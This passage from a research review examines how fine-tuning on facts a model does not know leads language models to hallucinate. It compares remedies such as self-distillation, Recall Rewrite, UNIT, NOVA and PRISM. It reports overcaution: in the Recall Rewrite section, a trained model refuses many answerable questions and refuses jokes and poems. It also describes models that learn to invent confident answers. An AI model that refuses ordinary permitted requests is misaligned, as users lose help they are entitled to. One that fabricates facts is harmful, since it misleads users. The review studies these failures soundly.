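The researchers then replaced between 5% and 100% of one attribute's examples with unknown ones. If they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown facts dominated. If they removed the known examples, leaving fewer examples, all of them unknown, the damage was severe even at the lowest shares.

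A dataset with a low overall share of unknown facts may therefore still do harm. A company could create such a dataset by adding a few questions about its own products to a large general one, because the model may know none of the answers to those questions. The harm also appeared after three epochs, an ordinary length for fine-tuning, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' largest losses came after 50.

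### What a model says when it doesn't know

None of these tests measures whether a model has become more likely to make up answers. If a model has not learned a person's birthplace, its accuracy is the same whether it invents one or declines to answer.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied the content of the answers that models invent. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can reduce its loss by learning one blind guess that suits them all. After training, it should give the same guess to other unfamiliar questions.

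One experiment tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half of those answers were B and half were C. On the second set, a model can halve its loss on unfamiliar questions without learning any facts. Its loss on each question is log 4 (1.39) if it spreads its probability evenly over all four letters, and log 2 (0.69) if it splits it evenly between B and C.

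The trained models behaved as predicted. Both usually chose the right answer to familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards an even spread over four letters, and the second model's moved towards B and C.

The researchers also trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions with short written answers:

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
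|---|---|
| True answers to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| True answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, but on random questions | Abstained no more often than on familiar questions |

The third model shows that including "I don't know" in the training data isn't enough. The phrase has to be paired with questions the model can't answer, or the model will produce it whether or not it can answer.

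Reinforcement learning with checkable answers produced a similar pattern. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In one version, "I don't know" also cost 3 points, and in the other it cost nothing. A random guess among four letters earns on average

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

This is better than −3 but worse than 0. Models trained with the first reward increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, while models trained with the second increasingly abstained. The training method mattered less than what it rewarded when the model didn't know the answer.

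This is the closest test of Schulman and Goldberg's argument, and it supports an important part of that argument, which is that the answers a model is trained on for unfamiliar questions affect how it later responds to other unfamiliar questions. But none of the experiments left the unfamiliar examples out of training. The researchers classed questions as unfamiliar because the base model answered them wrongly, so a model trained only on familiar questions might have invented just as many answers. The main experiments also used only LoRA on Llama 2 7B, with a check on another model of the same size.

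### Reward models guess too

Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to reward models, which they trained to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct and half were wrong. When all the unfamiliar examples were correct, the trained model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, whether they were right or wrong, and when all the unfamiliar examples were wrong, it gave them low scores.

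A language model trained with a reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims learns to make them. Kang and colleagues argue that underrating them is less harmful, since the language model then only learns to leave some things out. They tested this on short biographies and on plot summaries of books and films, using an automatic tool that splits a text into claims and looks them up. A text earned 2 points for each true claim and lost 3 for each false one.

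The researchers trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5. Many of those answers contained true claims that Llama 2 7B, the base for the reward model, had no way to recognise, so the reward model could learn to give unfamiliar claims high scores. They trained another on answers from Llama 2 7B itself. That model is usually wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so its unfamiliar claims mostly came with low scores. They call this second kind a conservative reward model.

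The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overrated texts on unfamiliar subjects, but the conservative one didn't. After reinforcement learning with each, the language models made about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false ones, and fewer than the instruction-tuned model too. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the instruction-tuned model described a yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

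These reward models learned from fact checks rather than people's preferences, but preference data could have the same problem if labellers reward true statements that the reward model can't recognise as true. The fix also requires checking the model's own answers, which costs money even if it takes far fewer checks than a full reinforcement learning run.

### Why learning new facts damages old ones

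In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied the loss of known facts again. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other, held-out highly known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended with accuracy 11 to 12 points below that of the versions trained only on known facts.

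They considered three possible causes:

- The model learns a habit of answering whether or not it knows, as Schulman suggested.
- The model runs out of room, and new facts push out old ones.
- New facts interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

To separate these, they taught the model made-up places and the countries they were in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and the choice of countries were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts in every case.

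Training on a million new facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points. When random identifiers replaced the names, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points at any scale from a thousand facts to a million. Changing the answers from real countries to invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the drop in accuracy depended on the names of the places.

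The researchers also made names that were partly random, and measured how similar the base model's internal representation of each kind of name was to those of real cities. With 10,000 new facts, the loss increased with the similarity:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
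| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of this kind of error, since the model could store a million facts about random identifiers with little loss. It is also evidence against a general habit of answering as the cause, because both training sets contained equally many unknown facts.

### The associative-memory formula

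Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's knowledge as an associative memory. Each subject x has a list of numbers k(x), called its key, and each answer y has a list u(y). The memory W adds up one term for every stored fact:

W = Σ u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

The model scores each answer y to a question about subject x as u(y) · W k(x), where k(x) is the subject's key, and gives the answer with the highest score. Different subjects' keys overlap, so changing one fact affects others. Each fact would be independent if every key were completely unlike the others.

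Suppose training takes a small step of size η towards the fact that subject j has answer a. The score of answer y for a different subject h then changes by about

η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(j) · k(h)]

where ū is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first bracket determines which answers gain, and the second is the overlap between the two subjects. For instance, say that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" would raise the score of Greece by 0.1 for a subject with the same key. If Milan's overlap with Bergadena is 0.7, the score of Greece for Milan rises by 0.07. If the overlap with a random identifier is 0.05, it rises by 0.005. If Italy leads Greece by 2 points for Milan, it would take 29 facts of the first sort to overturn that lead, or 400 of the second.

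In practice, the new facts push towards many countries and partly cancel out. Allowing for this, and using some simplifying assumptions, the researchers arrive at

probability of forgetting h ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

Here m is the lead of the correct answer, d is the length of the lists, and S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with h. The function g falls as its input rises, so the model is more likely to forget a fact if the correct answer has a small lead or if the fact overlaps with many new facts.

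The formula gives the right order for the four kinds of name at 10,000 facts, but it conflicts with another result if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. For a million random identifiers, S would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000, because a similarity can't exceed 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the random identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places.

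Much of the 0.45 may be a component shared by almost all text in the model. If so, the overlap that matters would be much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative. They also assume that the keys stay fixed during training, but they found that the representations of held-out places moved, about twice as far with name-like places as with random identifiers.

Dang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how strongly the model attends to the person's name when it answers. Training on unknown facts weakened this attention, and the more it weakened, the more known facts the model got wrong. When they added a penalty to keep the attention layers' output unchanged, the model lost fewer known facts. But on the EntityQuestions test, its attention to names fell even further while its accuracy improved, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

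They also found that the damage was greater on questions with similar wording than on questions with the same meaning. They taught the model unknown facts through questions that needed a step of reasoning, such as which academic field a person's degree belongs to, and then tested it on variations of those questions. Scores fell by 16.6 points when the wording was similar but the meaning was different, and by 6.7 points when the meaning was the same but the wording was different.

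Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording the same and varied the names, while Dang and colleagues varied the wording. In both cases, the model's performance fell most on questions that resembled the ones it had trained on. The two effects could easily occur together, but neither group varied both names and wording.

### Keeping the old facts

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to an earlier version of itself. They first train for one epoch on known facts, so that the model learns the question format, and save a copy as the teacher. They then train on known and unknown facts together with the loss

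loss = ordinary loss + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model)

The KL term is averaged over the tokens of the training text, and λ is 1 in the main experiments.

Using the base model as the teacher worked badly, as a KL penalty had for Shi and colleagues. The student learned new facts more slowly, and its accuracy on known facts was the lowest of all the starting points tested. Saving the teacher after one epoch largely avoids the problem, because by then it has learned the task but not yet the new facts.

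They compared this with other methods on the same data:

| Training method | Known facts, held out | Unknown facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| LoRA, best setting | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary, without unknown facts | 95.8% | none in the data |

Self-distillation cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalties on changes to the model's parameters reduced the loss much less. This fits the interference account, in which the damage comes from changes in the scores of competing answers. Applying the KL penalty to only the 76 tokens to which the teacher assigned the highest probabilities worked about as well as applying it to all tokens, while applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

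Training only the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, works for a different reason. The model learned to answer in the right format but learned almost none of the unknown facts, so there was little to interfere with the facts it already knew. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, was as harmful as training the whole model. One of the paper's appendices describes training all the attention parameters as insufficient, which contradicts the results in the table.

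As a remedy, Dang and colleagues changed the order of the data, training a model first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the total. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained only on known facts, and did much better than one trained on the same examples in random order. Putting just 5% known facts at the end also helped considerably.

### The test on Alpaca's data

Instruction-tuning data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 of the Alpaca demonstrations for five epochs. A larger model picked out the examples that contained facts and wrote questions about those facts. The researchers tested on 229 held-out questions that the base model could answer reliably when the prompt included worked examples.

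| Model | Answers preferred to the reference | Known facts at the end | Change from the peak of 86.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Ordinary instruction-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

Both remedies seem to work on ordinary data, but the test is small. The loss of 7.4 points amounts to 17 questions, and ordinary instruction-tuning lost only six questions compared with the base model. The preference scores varied by a point or two when the researchers repeated the test on the same model, so self-distillation's lead on that measure means little.

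With ordinary instruction-tuning, accuracy on known facts peaked at 86.9% after three epochs, so stopping there would have kept the facts without any special method. But the researchers chose to stop after the fourth epoch because its answers were the most preferred, and by then accuracy had fallen to 80.3%. Developers who use early stopping could therefore miss most of the loss if they judge only the quality of the answers and don't also test known facts.

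### What remains of the guessing argument

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues thought that errors probably spread to new kinds of question because the model had learned to give answers it had no basis for. Two years later, Gekhman and other researchers attributed such errors mainly to interference. The experiment with random identifiers makes interference the better explanation for a model's loss of facts it knew.

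Schulman and Goldberg's argument, however, is mainly about questions the model could never answer. Suppose training on a million random identifiers teaches a model to name a country for any place. It would still answer "Italy" when asked about Milan, because it knows that fact and nothing has interfered with it, so it would score perfectly on known facts. It would also confidently name a country for a village it has never heard of. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this, so their evidence counts against the habit of guessing only as an explanation for the loss of known facts.

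Kang and colleagues studied questions the model couldn't answer, and found that its responses followed the training examples. A fuller test would combine the two designs. It would take a model that sometimes answers "I don't know", train one copy on known facts and another on facts about random identifiers, and count how often each copy made up an answer to a question about an unknown fact. If the second copy guessed more often but still answered correctly where Milan is, then unknown facts would cause two separate problems, a habit of guessing and interference with old facts.

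Self-distillation keeps a model close to its teacher, so it can help the model retain facts the teacher has learned. But if the teacher already guesses when it lacks a fact, self-distillation will probably preserve that behaviour too.

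## Instruction-tuning within the limits of what a model knows

Self-distillation protects old facts by changing the loss while leaving the training answers unchanged. A developer can instead keep the ordinary loss and edit the answers so that they contain only claims the base model can already produce. The model would then learn what a good answer looks like without being trained to state facts it doesn't know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning and compare several ways of doing it. The main difficulty is determining whether the base model knows each claim.

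### How Recall Rewrite edits an answer

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, questions the base model about the claims in every training answer. A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, does the rest of the work:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into single claims and marks the ones that depend on stored knowledge. Opinions and conclusions drawn from the prompt don't, so they always stay. Some knowledge is implicit, since writing a haiku requires knowing that the form has three lines.
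2. It writes five questions about each knowledge-dependent claim. Each question has to make sense without the original conversation.
3. The base model answers each question twice, with some randomness, which gives ten replies per claim.
4. GPT-5 mini labels each reply according to whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. A fixed rule decides whether the base model knows the claim.
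6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without anything that states or implies an unknown claim. If too little is left, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

For the rule in step 5, let eⱼ be the number of replies to question j that support the claim, and dⱼ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

eⱼ ≥ 1 for at least two questions, and dⱼ ≥ 1 for at most two questions

The rule requires more than one supporting question because a badly written question can give the answer away. It allows two contradicting questions because a vague question can have several right answers. It tests what the base model recalls, not whether it is true, so a misconception shared by the model and the person who wrote the answer stays in the answer.

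### What happened to a claim about dark matter

One training answer says that dark matter is a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field, and that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. GPT-5 mini wrote five questions about the percentage. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered 27% in all ten replies. Its replies contradicted the claim on all five questions and supported it on none, so the claim failed both halves of the rule. The rewritten answer keeps the description of dark matter and drops the percentage.

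The deleted claim was true. Dark matter makes up about 27% of the universe's total mass and energy, which is a different quantity from its share of matter. One of the replies also put ordinary matter at 5%, which makes dark matter 27 / (27 + 5), or 84%, of all matter. The model therefore had the numbers behind the deleted claim but applied them to the wrong total.

Because the rule counts questions, not replies, the wording of the questions matters a lot. Another claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Every question asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten replies gave the right year, but three, each to a different question, named the wrong city. The rule allows contradictions on at most two questions, so the claim was removed. An almost identical claim was kept because its questions mentioned Kraków as the previous capital.

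Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,468 answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Qwen 3 4B failed to recall 8,199 of the 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims, or about a fifth. Nearly a fifth of those failures involved no contradiction, but GPT-5 mini accepted too few replies as support. The average answer shrank from 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 302 answers became refusals.

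### Fewer false claims, and fewer true ones

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen 3 4B on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones. They asked both models for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and for descriptions of 500 things from WildHalu, a test covering subjects such as computing, finance and geography. An automatic checker split each response into claims and looked them up. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published percentages.

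| Test and training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, ordinary instruction-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Biographies, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| WildHalu, ordinary instruction-tuning | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,460 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu, Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,160 | 84.2% |

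On biographies, Recall Rewrite avoided about 7,000 false claims and lost 2,500 true ones. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses c points, as in the earlier scoring of answers. Recall Rewrite then raises the total score on biographies if c is above about 0.36, but on WildHalu, where the ordinary model was already right most of the time, c has to be above about 1.5. The method is therefore a good choice for obscure subjects, but a questionable one where a model is mostly right and mistakes do little harm.

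The paper's headline measure, FActScore, makes the gain look larger. It is the average share of supported claims per response, but this version counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100. On biographies, the score rose from 34.1 with ordinary instruction-tuning to 76.4 with the paper's method. If refusals are left out, the scores work out at 33.6 and 52.4. If refusals count as zero, ordinary instruction-tuning scores higher, at 33.3 against 26.0.

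Leaving out refusals still somewhat overstates Recall Rewrite's benefit, because the model mostly refused to write about people it had learned little about. For the 248 people about whom both models wrote a biography, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The Recall Rewrite model's supported share was therefore about 56%, compared with 49% for the ordinary model, so well over half of the 20-point improvement came from the model's refusals.

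The refusals were well chosen, however. The ordinary model wrote biographies for 248 of the 252 people that the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe, and in 224 of those biographies fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision.

Sometimes the training brought out knowledge that the ordinary model had failed to use. The ordinary model described Monocle3 as a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described it as software for analysing genetic data from single cells. But when the Recall Rewrite model guessed, it could be just as wrong. It wrongly described the Pokémon Glaceon as having wings, and only 6 of the 21 claims that the checker could settle were true.

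### Same refusals, different claims

The rewritten dataset differs from the original in two ways, since it contains fewer unknown claims and 302 refusals. Becker and colleagues separated the two by building three datasets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers. They varied only which knowledge-dependent claims the ordinary answers kept:

| Known claims among those kept | Claims per training answer | Refusals on biographies | Supported claims | Share supported |
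|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This comes close to the missing test of whether training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. All three models saw the same refusals in training. The model whose other training answers contained only known claims refused 214 times, while the one whose other answers contained only unknown claims refused four times. The habit of answering regardless, which Schulman and Goldberg predicted, explains why a model would stop refusing, while interference with old facts doesn't obviously explain it.

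Accuracy fell by 12 points when the share of known claims dropped from 100% to 50%, but barely changed when it dropped from 50% to zero. The training sets also differ in the number of claims per answer, because unknown claims are rarer, and the test covers only one model and one dataset. Even training with no known claims gave higher accuracy than ordinary instruction-tuning (36.0%), so shorter answers or the refusals themselves may help a little.

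The headline result evidently depends on the number of refusals in the training data, not just on the use of known claims. Cutting the refusals from 302 to 100 while keeping the usual filter reduced the number of biographies the model refused from 252 to 66 and lowered the supported share from 56.2% to 43.9%.

On a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite had a smaller effect on biographies. The supported share rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, refusals rose from 3 to 120, and supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. OLMo's developers also published their own finished assistant, trained with preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On biographies, it refused 229 times but made 4,860 supported claims, with a supported share of 51.8%. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite had the higher share, at 82.7% against 78.5%. The two models learned from different data, so this comparison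 can't settle which method is better, but it shows that a model can refuse often without losing as many supported claims.

### Filtering by the model's confidence

Collecting and judging ten replies for every claim is laborious, and a model's own probabilities offer a shortcut. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, use them in a method called UNIT. (This is a different group from the one that developed DFT.)

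For each token of a claim, UNIT looks at the alternatives the base model might have written there. A separate model sorts them by whether they agree with the claim, contradict it or do neither. The token's confidence score is

P(alternatives that agree) / [P(alternatives that agree) + P(alternatives that contradict)]

Suppose a claim gives someone's birth year as 1932, and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to 1932, 0.5 to other years and 0.2 to a place name. The score is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. Leaving out the place name is sensible because its probability reflects uncertainty about what to mention next, not about the year. UNIT multiplies the scores of all the tokens in the claim and subtracts the result from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty. The most uncertain quarter of the claims in the dataset count as unfamiliar, regardless of how much the model knows.

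Wu and colleagues used these labels in two ways. One was to delete the unfamiliar claims from the training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on long human-written answers full of niche detail. With the unedited answers, 56.5% of the claims in the model's biographies were true after training on a tenth of the dataset, and 50.2% after training on all of it. Once the unfamiliar claims were deleted, more data raised accuracy. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers less helpful, but it was told to ignore correctness, so an invented detail could count in an answer's favour. Part of the trade-off between accuracy and helpfulness therefore comes from how the researchers measured helpfulness.

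The other version of UNIT keeps the whole answer and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. This did not significantly reduce helpfulness or accuracy, but the lists were poor at identifying false claims. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims listed and the share of true claims left off, was between 50% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Even with the best possible cut-off, this confidence measure would have reached only about 62%. A user who checked the listed claims would do a lot of extra work and still miss many errors.

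Becker and colleagues included UNIT, the deleting version, in their comparison. On biographies, it raised the supported share of claims from 36.0% to 45.1% with only three refusals, and left the number of supported claims almost unchanged at 5,043. On WildHalu, it made slightly more supported claims than ordinary instruction-tuning and fewer unsupported ones. Recall Rewrite avoids many more errors, but UNIT loses hardly any true claims. With only 100 refusals in its training data, Recall Rewrite did slightly worse than UNIT on biographies and made about 2,000 fewer supported claims.

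Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, drop whole training examples instead of single claims. Their method, NOVA, has the base model answer each instruction several times and groups the replies by meaning. If seven replies out of ten mean the same as the training answer, the answer's familiarity is 0.7. NOVA divides this by a measure of how scattered the replies are in the model's internal representations. It ranks the examples by the resulting score and by quality, as scored by a reward model, then averages the two ranks and keeps the top 5 to 15% of examples.

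LLaMA 3 8B scored 50.3 on biographies when trained on the 5% of Alpaca's data most familiar to it, compared with 42.4 when trained on the full dataset. Training on 5% subsets chosen in three other ways, without regard to familiarity, gave scores of about 48. Most of the gain therefore came from using far less data, or better data, and about 2 points came from choosing familiar examples.

The two halves of the ranking also conflict. When Si and colleagues chose examples by familiarity alone from a version of Alpaca's data with answers from GPT-4, the biography score rose from 50.5 to 55.6, but an instruction-following score fell from 64.6 to 48.6. Familiar examples are often simple, and a model trained only on simple examples may not learn to handle complicated requests.

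### Softening the loss on risky facts

A developer can also leave a doubtful claim in the answer and train on it less firmly. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, do this with data in which every sentence has a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that its facts lack support. A sentence that builds on an earlier, riskier one takes on the higher risk. For tokens that state facts, PRISM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

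penalty = −λ · α · log(1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability for the demonstrated token, α is the risk, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The ordinary loss pushes the token's score up by 1 − p, and the penalty pushes it down by λαp. If both terms average over the same number of tokens, then with λ = 0.1 and a risk of 0.5 they balance at a probability of about 0.95. The model still learns the claim, but training no longer pushes the token's probability towards 1.

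The penalty applies only if the demonstrated token is already the model's top choice and would stay on top after its probability was multiplied by 1 − α. This condition prevents PRISM from teaching a different answer by accident. Oddly, it also exempts the riskiest facts from the penalty, because the probability of a token with a risk of 1 would drop to zero and the token would fail the test.

On three base models, PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests by 0.5, 2.8 and 1.4 points over ordinary instruction-tuning, without lowering the average on general tests. The smallest gain looks fragile, since penalties of 0.01 and 0.5, one weaker and one stronger than the penalty used, both left that model slightly below ordinary instruction-tuning. The factual tests also give the model documents to work from, so they measure whether it sticks to a supplied text and are weak evidence of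 whether it invents facts from memory.

Xu and colleagues ran NOVA on the same tests, using a different model to judge quality. NOVA raised the average factual score of two Qwen models but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.5 to 67.2, so its benefits may not carry over reliably to other data and tests.

### Training on half-known facts first

All these methods treat the base model's knowledge as fixed, but Gekhman and colleagues found that training on "maybe known" facts makes a model better at recalling other facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used this finding to decide the order of training. They trained a model only on maybe-known facts, then retested its knowledge. In a second round, they trained it on the facts that now counted as maybe known, including some it had barely known or not known before. They also mixed in a fifth of the facts the model now knew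 well, to limit forgetting.

The second round raised Qwen2 7B's accuracy on new questions from 33.0% to 33.8%, and LLaMA 3 8B's from 39.2% to 39.6%. A third round didn't help. The 24% increase in acquired knowledge reported in the paper's summary refers to facts in the training data. The first round increased the number of well-known training facts by 15,533, and the second added another 3,732, which is 24% of the first round's gain.

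Some of the apparent progress was noise. After the first round of training, 6,821 weakly known or unknown facts had moved up to maybe known, but 5,285 also moved up when Li and colleagues tested the untrained model twice. Stronger evidence of real progress is that 3,618 such facts became well known after training, while none did on a retest. Training on some facts does seem to help the model with others, but the order of the data makes only a small difference to accuracy.

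### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Deleting an unknown claim doesn't teach a model what to do when someone asks for it. *R-Tuning*, by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, is part of the research on training models to say "I don't know". Wu and colleagues group it with other attempts to improve models' calibration, and object that this work hasn't covered the human-written answers developers use to make models helpful.

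Kang and colleagues' experiment on TriviaQA showed that refusals have to be paired with questions the model can't answer. Recall Rewrite does this automatically by writing a refusal when too few known claims remain in an answer, but it makes mistakes. Seven of its 302 refusals replaced answers from which it had removed nothing. One of those answers used simple logic to address whether someone who had eaten no food that day could have eaten pizza. Almost a third of the refusals replaced answers containing code, whereas only 14% of the other answers contained code. In one case, a refusal replaced a program for generating a number sequence because of one doubtful claim about how to number the terms.

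The trained model repeated these mistakes. Becker and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, which they made by replacing a real thing with an invented one. It refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary instruction-tuning. But it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%, as calculated from the published precision and recall. Some of those refusals may be right, since a model with only 4 billion parameters may be unable to answer some questions that have known answers.

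That justification doesn't apply to creative writing. On a test of following precise instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 requests, and most of those it refused were for jokes, poems and riddles. It told someone who wanted a joke about a tax official that it had insufficient information. The training data contained a refusal to tell a funny joke. The 30 refusals accounted for the entire drop on that test, from 57.5% to 54.3%. On school maths, the model refused no requests, and the 2.3-point drop came from ordinary errors. The researchers suggest that never refusing when no claim has been removed would be a simple partial fix.

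### What the editing costs

Running GPT-5 mini on the 3,468 OpenAssistant answers cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents each. That excludes the cost of the nearly 400,000 short replies the base model had to write. At the same rates, a dataset the size of OLMo 2's (939,000 examples) would cost about $12,000 and need more than 100 million replies. This is cheap compared with human-written demonstrations, but Becker and colleagues still consider the method too expensive for large datasets and more useful for diagnosis.

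The edited data also fits only one base model, because another will know different things. The claims and questions, which account for about two-thirds of the GPT-5 mini bill, don't depend on the base model, so a developer who switches models could reuse them. The developer would still have to collect new replies, judge them and rewrite the answers. Data edited for an older model would leave out facts that an improved one could have used.

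Knowledge-aligned training can't add knowledge, either. If a company wanted an assistant to describe its new products, the method would delete the claims about them. Becker and colleagues recommend adding new facts in other ways, such as continuing the original next-token training or giving the model documents to consult when it answers.

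## Whether preference-based training reduces hallucination

A labeller who spots an invented fact in one answer can choose the other, so comparisons could in principle train a model to stop making things up. Schulman and Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to have that effect. Results from the first well-known model trained with RLHF seemed to show the opposite effect.

### InstructGPT's made-up facts

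OpenAI's labellers recorded whether each answer contained a hallucination, as a simple yes or no. The measure covered only closed-domain tasks, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, such as summarising a supplied article. OpenAI published these rates in January 2022, combining models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters:

| Model | Closed-domain answers with made-up facts |
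|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 41.4% |
| After instruction-tuning | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT (after RLHF) | 17.2% |

In the paper, Ouyang and colleagues give InstructGPT's rate as 21% instead of 17.2%. By either figure, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 but more than twice as often as the instruction-tuned models.

In the comments on Goldberg's essay, one reader was puzzled that people blamed instruction-tuning for hallucination and credited RLHF with reducing it, when InstructGPT's results showed the reverse. Another replied that combining the model sizes was misleading, and that instruction-tuning came out ahead only at 175 billion parameters, by less than RLHF's lead on other measures, such as attempting the right task.

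Ouyang and colleagues did combine the sizes, because they had too little data to report them separately in the main results, and they chart each size in an appendix. But the gap can't be both small and confined to the largest model. The combined gap of 9.4 points is an average over the three sizes. If RLHF did no worse than instruction-tuning in the two smaller models, the gap in the largest must be at least 9.4 points, and about 28 points if each size counted equally. (This assumes that the ratings for each method covered a similar mix of sizes.)

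The critic was therefore right about the numbers, but those numbers don't test Schulman and Goldberg's argument, which is about questions a model answers from memory. The sample was also narrow, since summarising, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text made up only about 9% of customers' prompts.

The yes-or-no measure also penalises long answers. If every sentence has a 4% chance of containing something unsupported, a two-sentence answer will contain a hallucination 7.8% of the time and a five-sentence answer 18.5% of the time. If RLHF made answers longer, that alone could have raised the hallucination rate.

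Another possible reason is that training and evaluation had different priorities. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

### The opposite order on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, gives the model no source text, so it is closer to the case Schulman and Goldberg had in mind. OpenAI reported TruthfulQA scores (higher is better) of 0.224 for GPT-3, 0.206 after instruction-tuning and 0.413 for InstructGPT.

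The paper breaks the results down by model size. It also includes two versions of RLHF. The plain version uses only the reward and the KL penalty. The version called InstructGPT also continues to train on some of GPT-3's original text, which OpenAI added because RLHF had lowered scores on some academic tests. Each cell gives the share of answers that were true, followed by the share that were both true and informative:

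| Parameters | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned | Plain RLHF | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2%, 19.3% | 32.4%, 26.7% | 54.6%, 52.4% | 29.7%, 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 22.0%, 18.6% | 43.6%, 25.3% | 58.6%, 57.4% | 47.6%, 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 28.4%, 25.1% | 51.5%, 27.1% | 75.5%, 75.2% | 71.2%, 68.9% |

About half of the largest instruction-tuned model's answers were true, but nearly half of those were uninformative, whereas almost all of InstructGPT's true answers were informative. On this test, RLHF led to fewer false answers and more useful ones, except in the smallest InstructGPT model.

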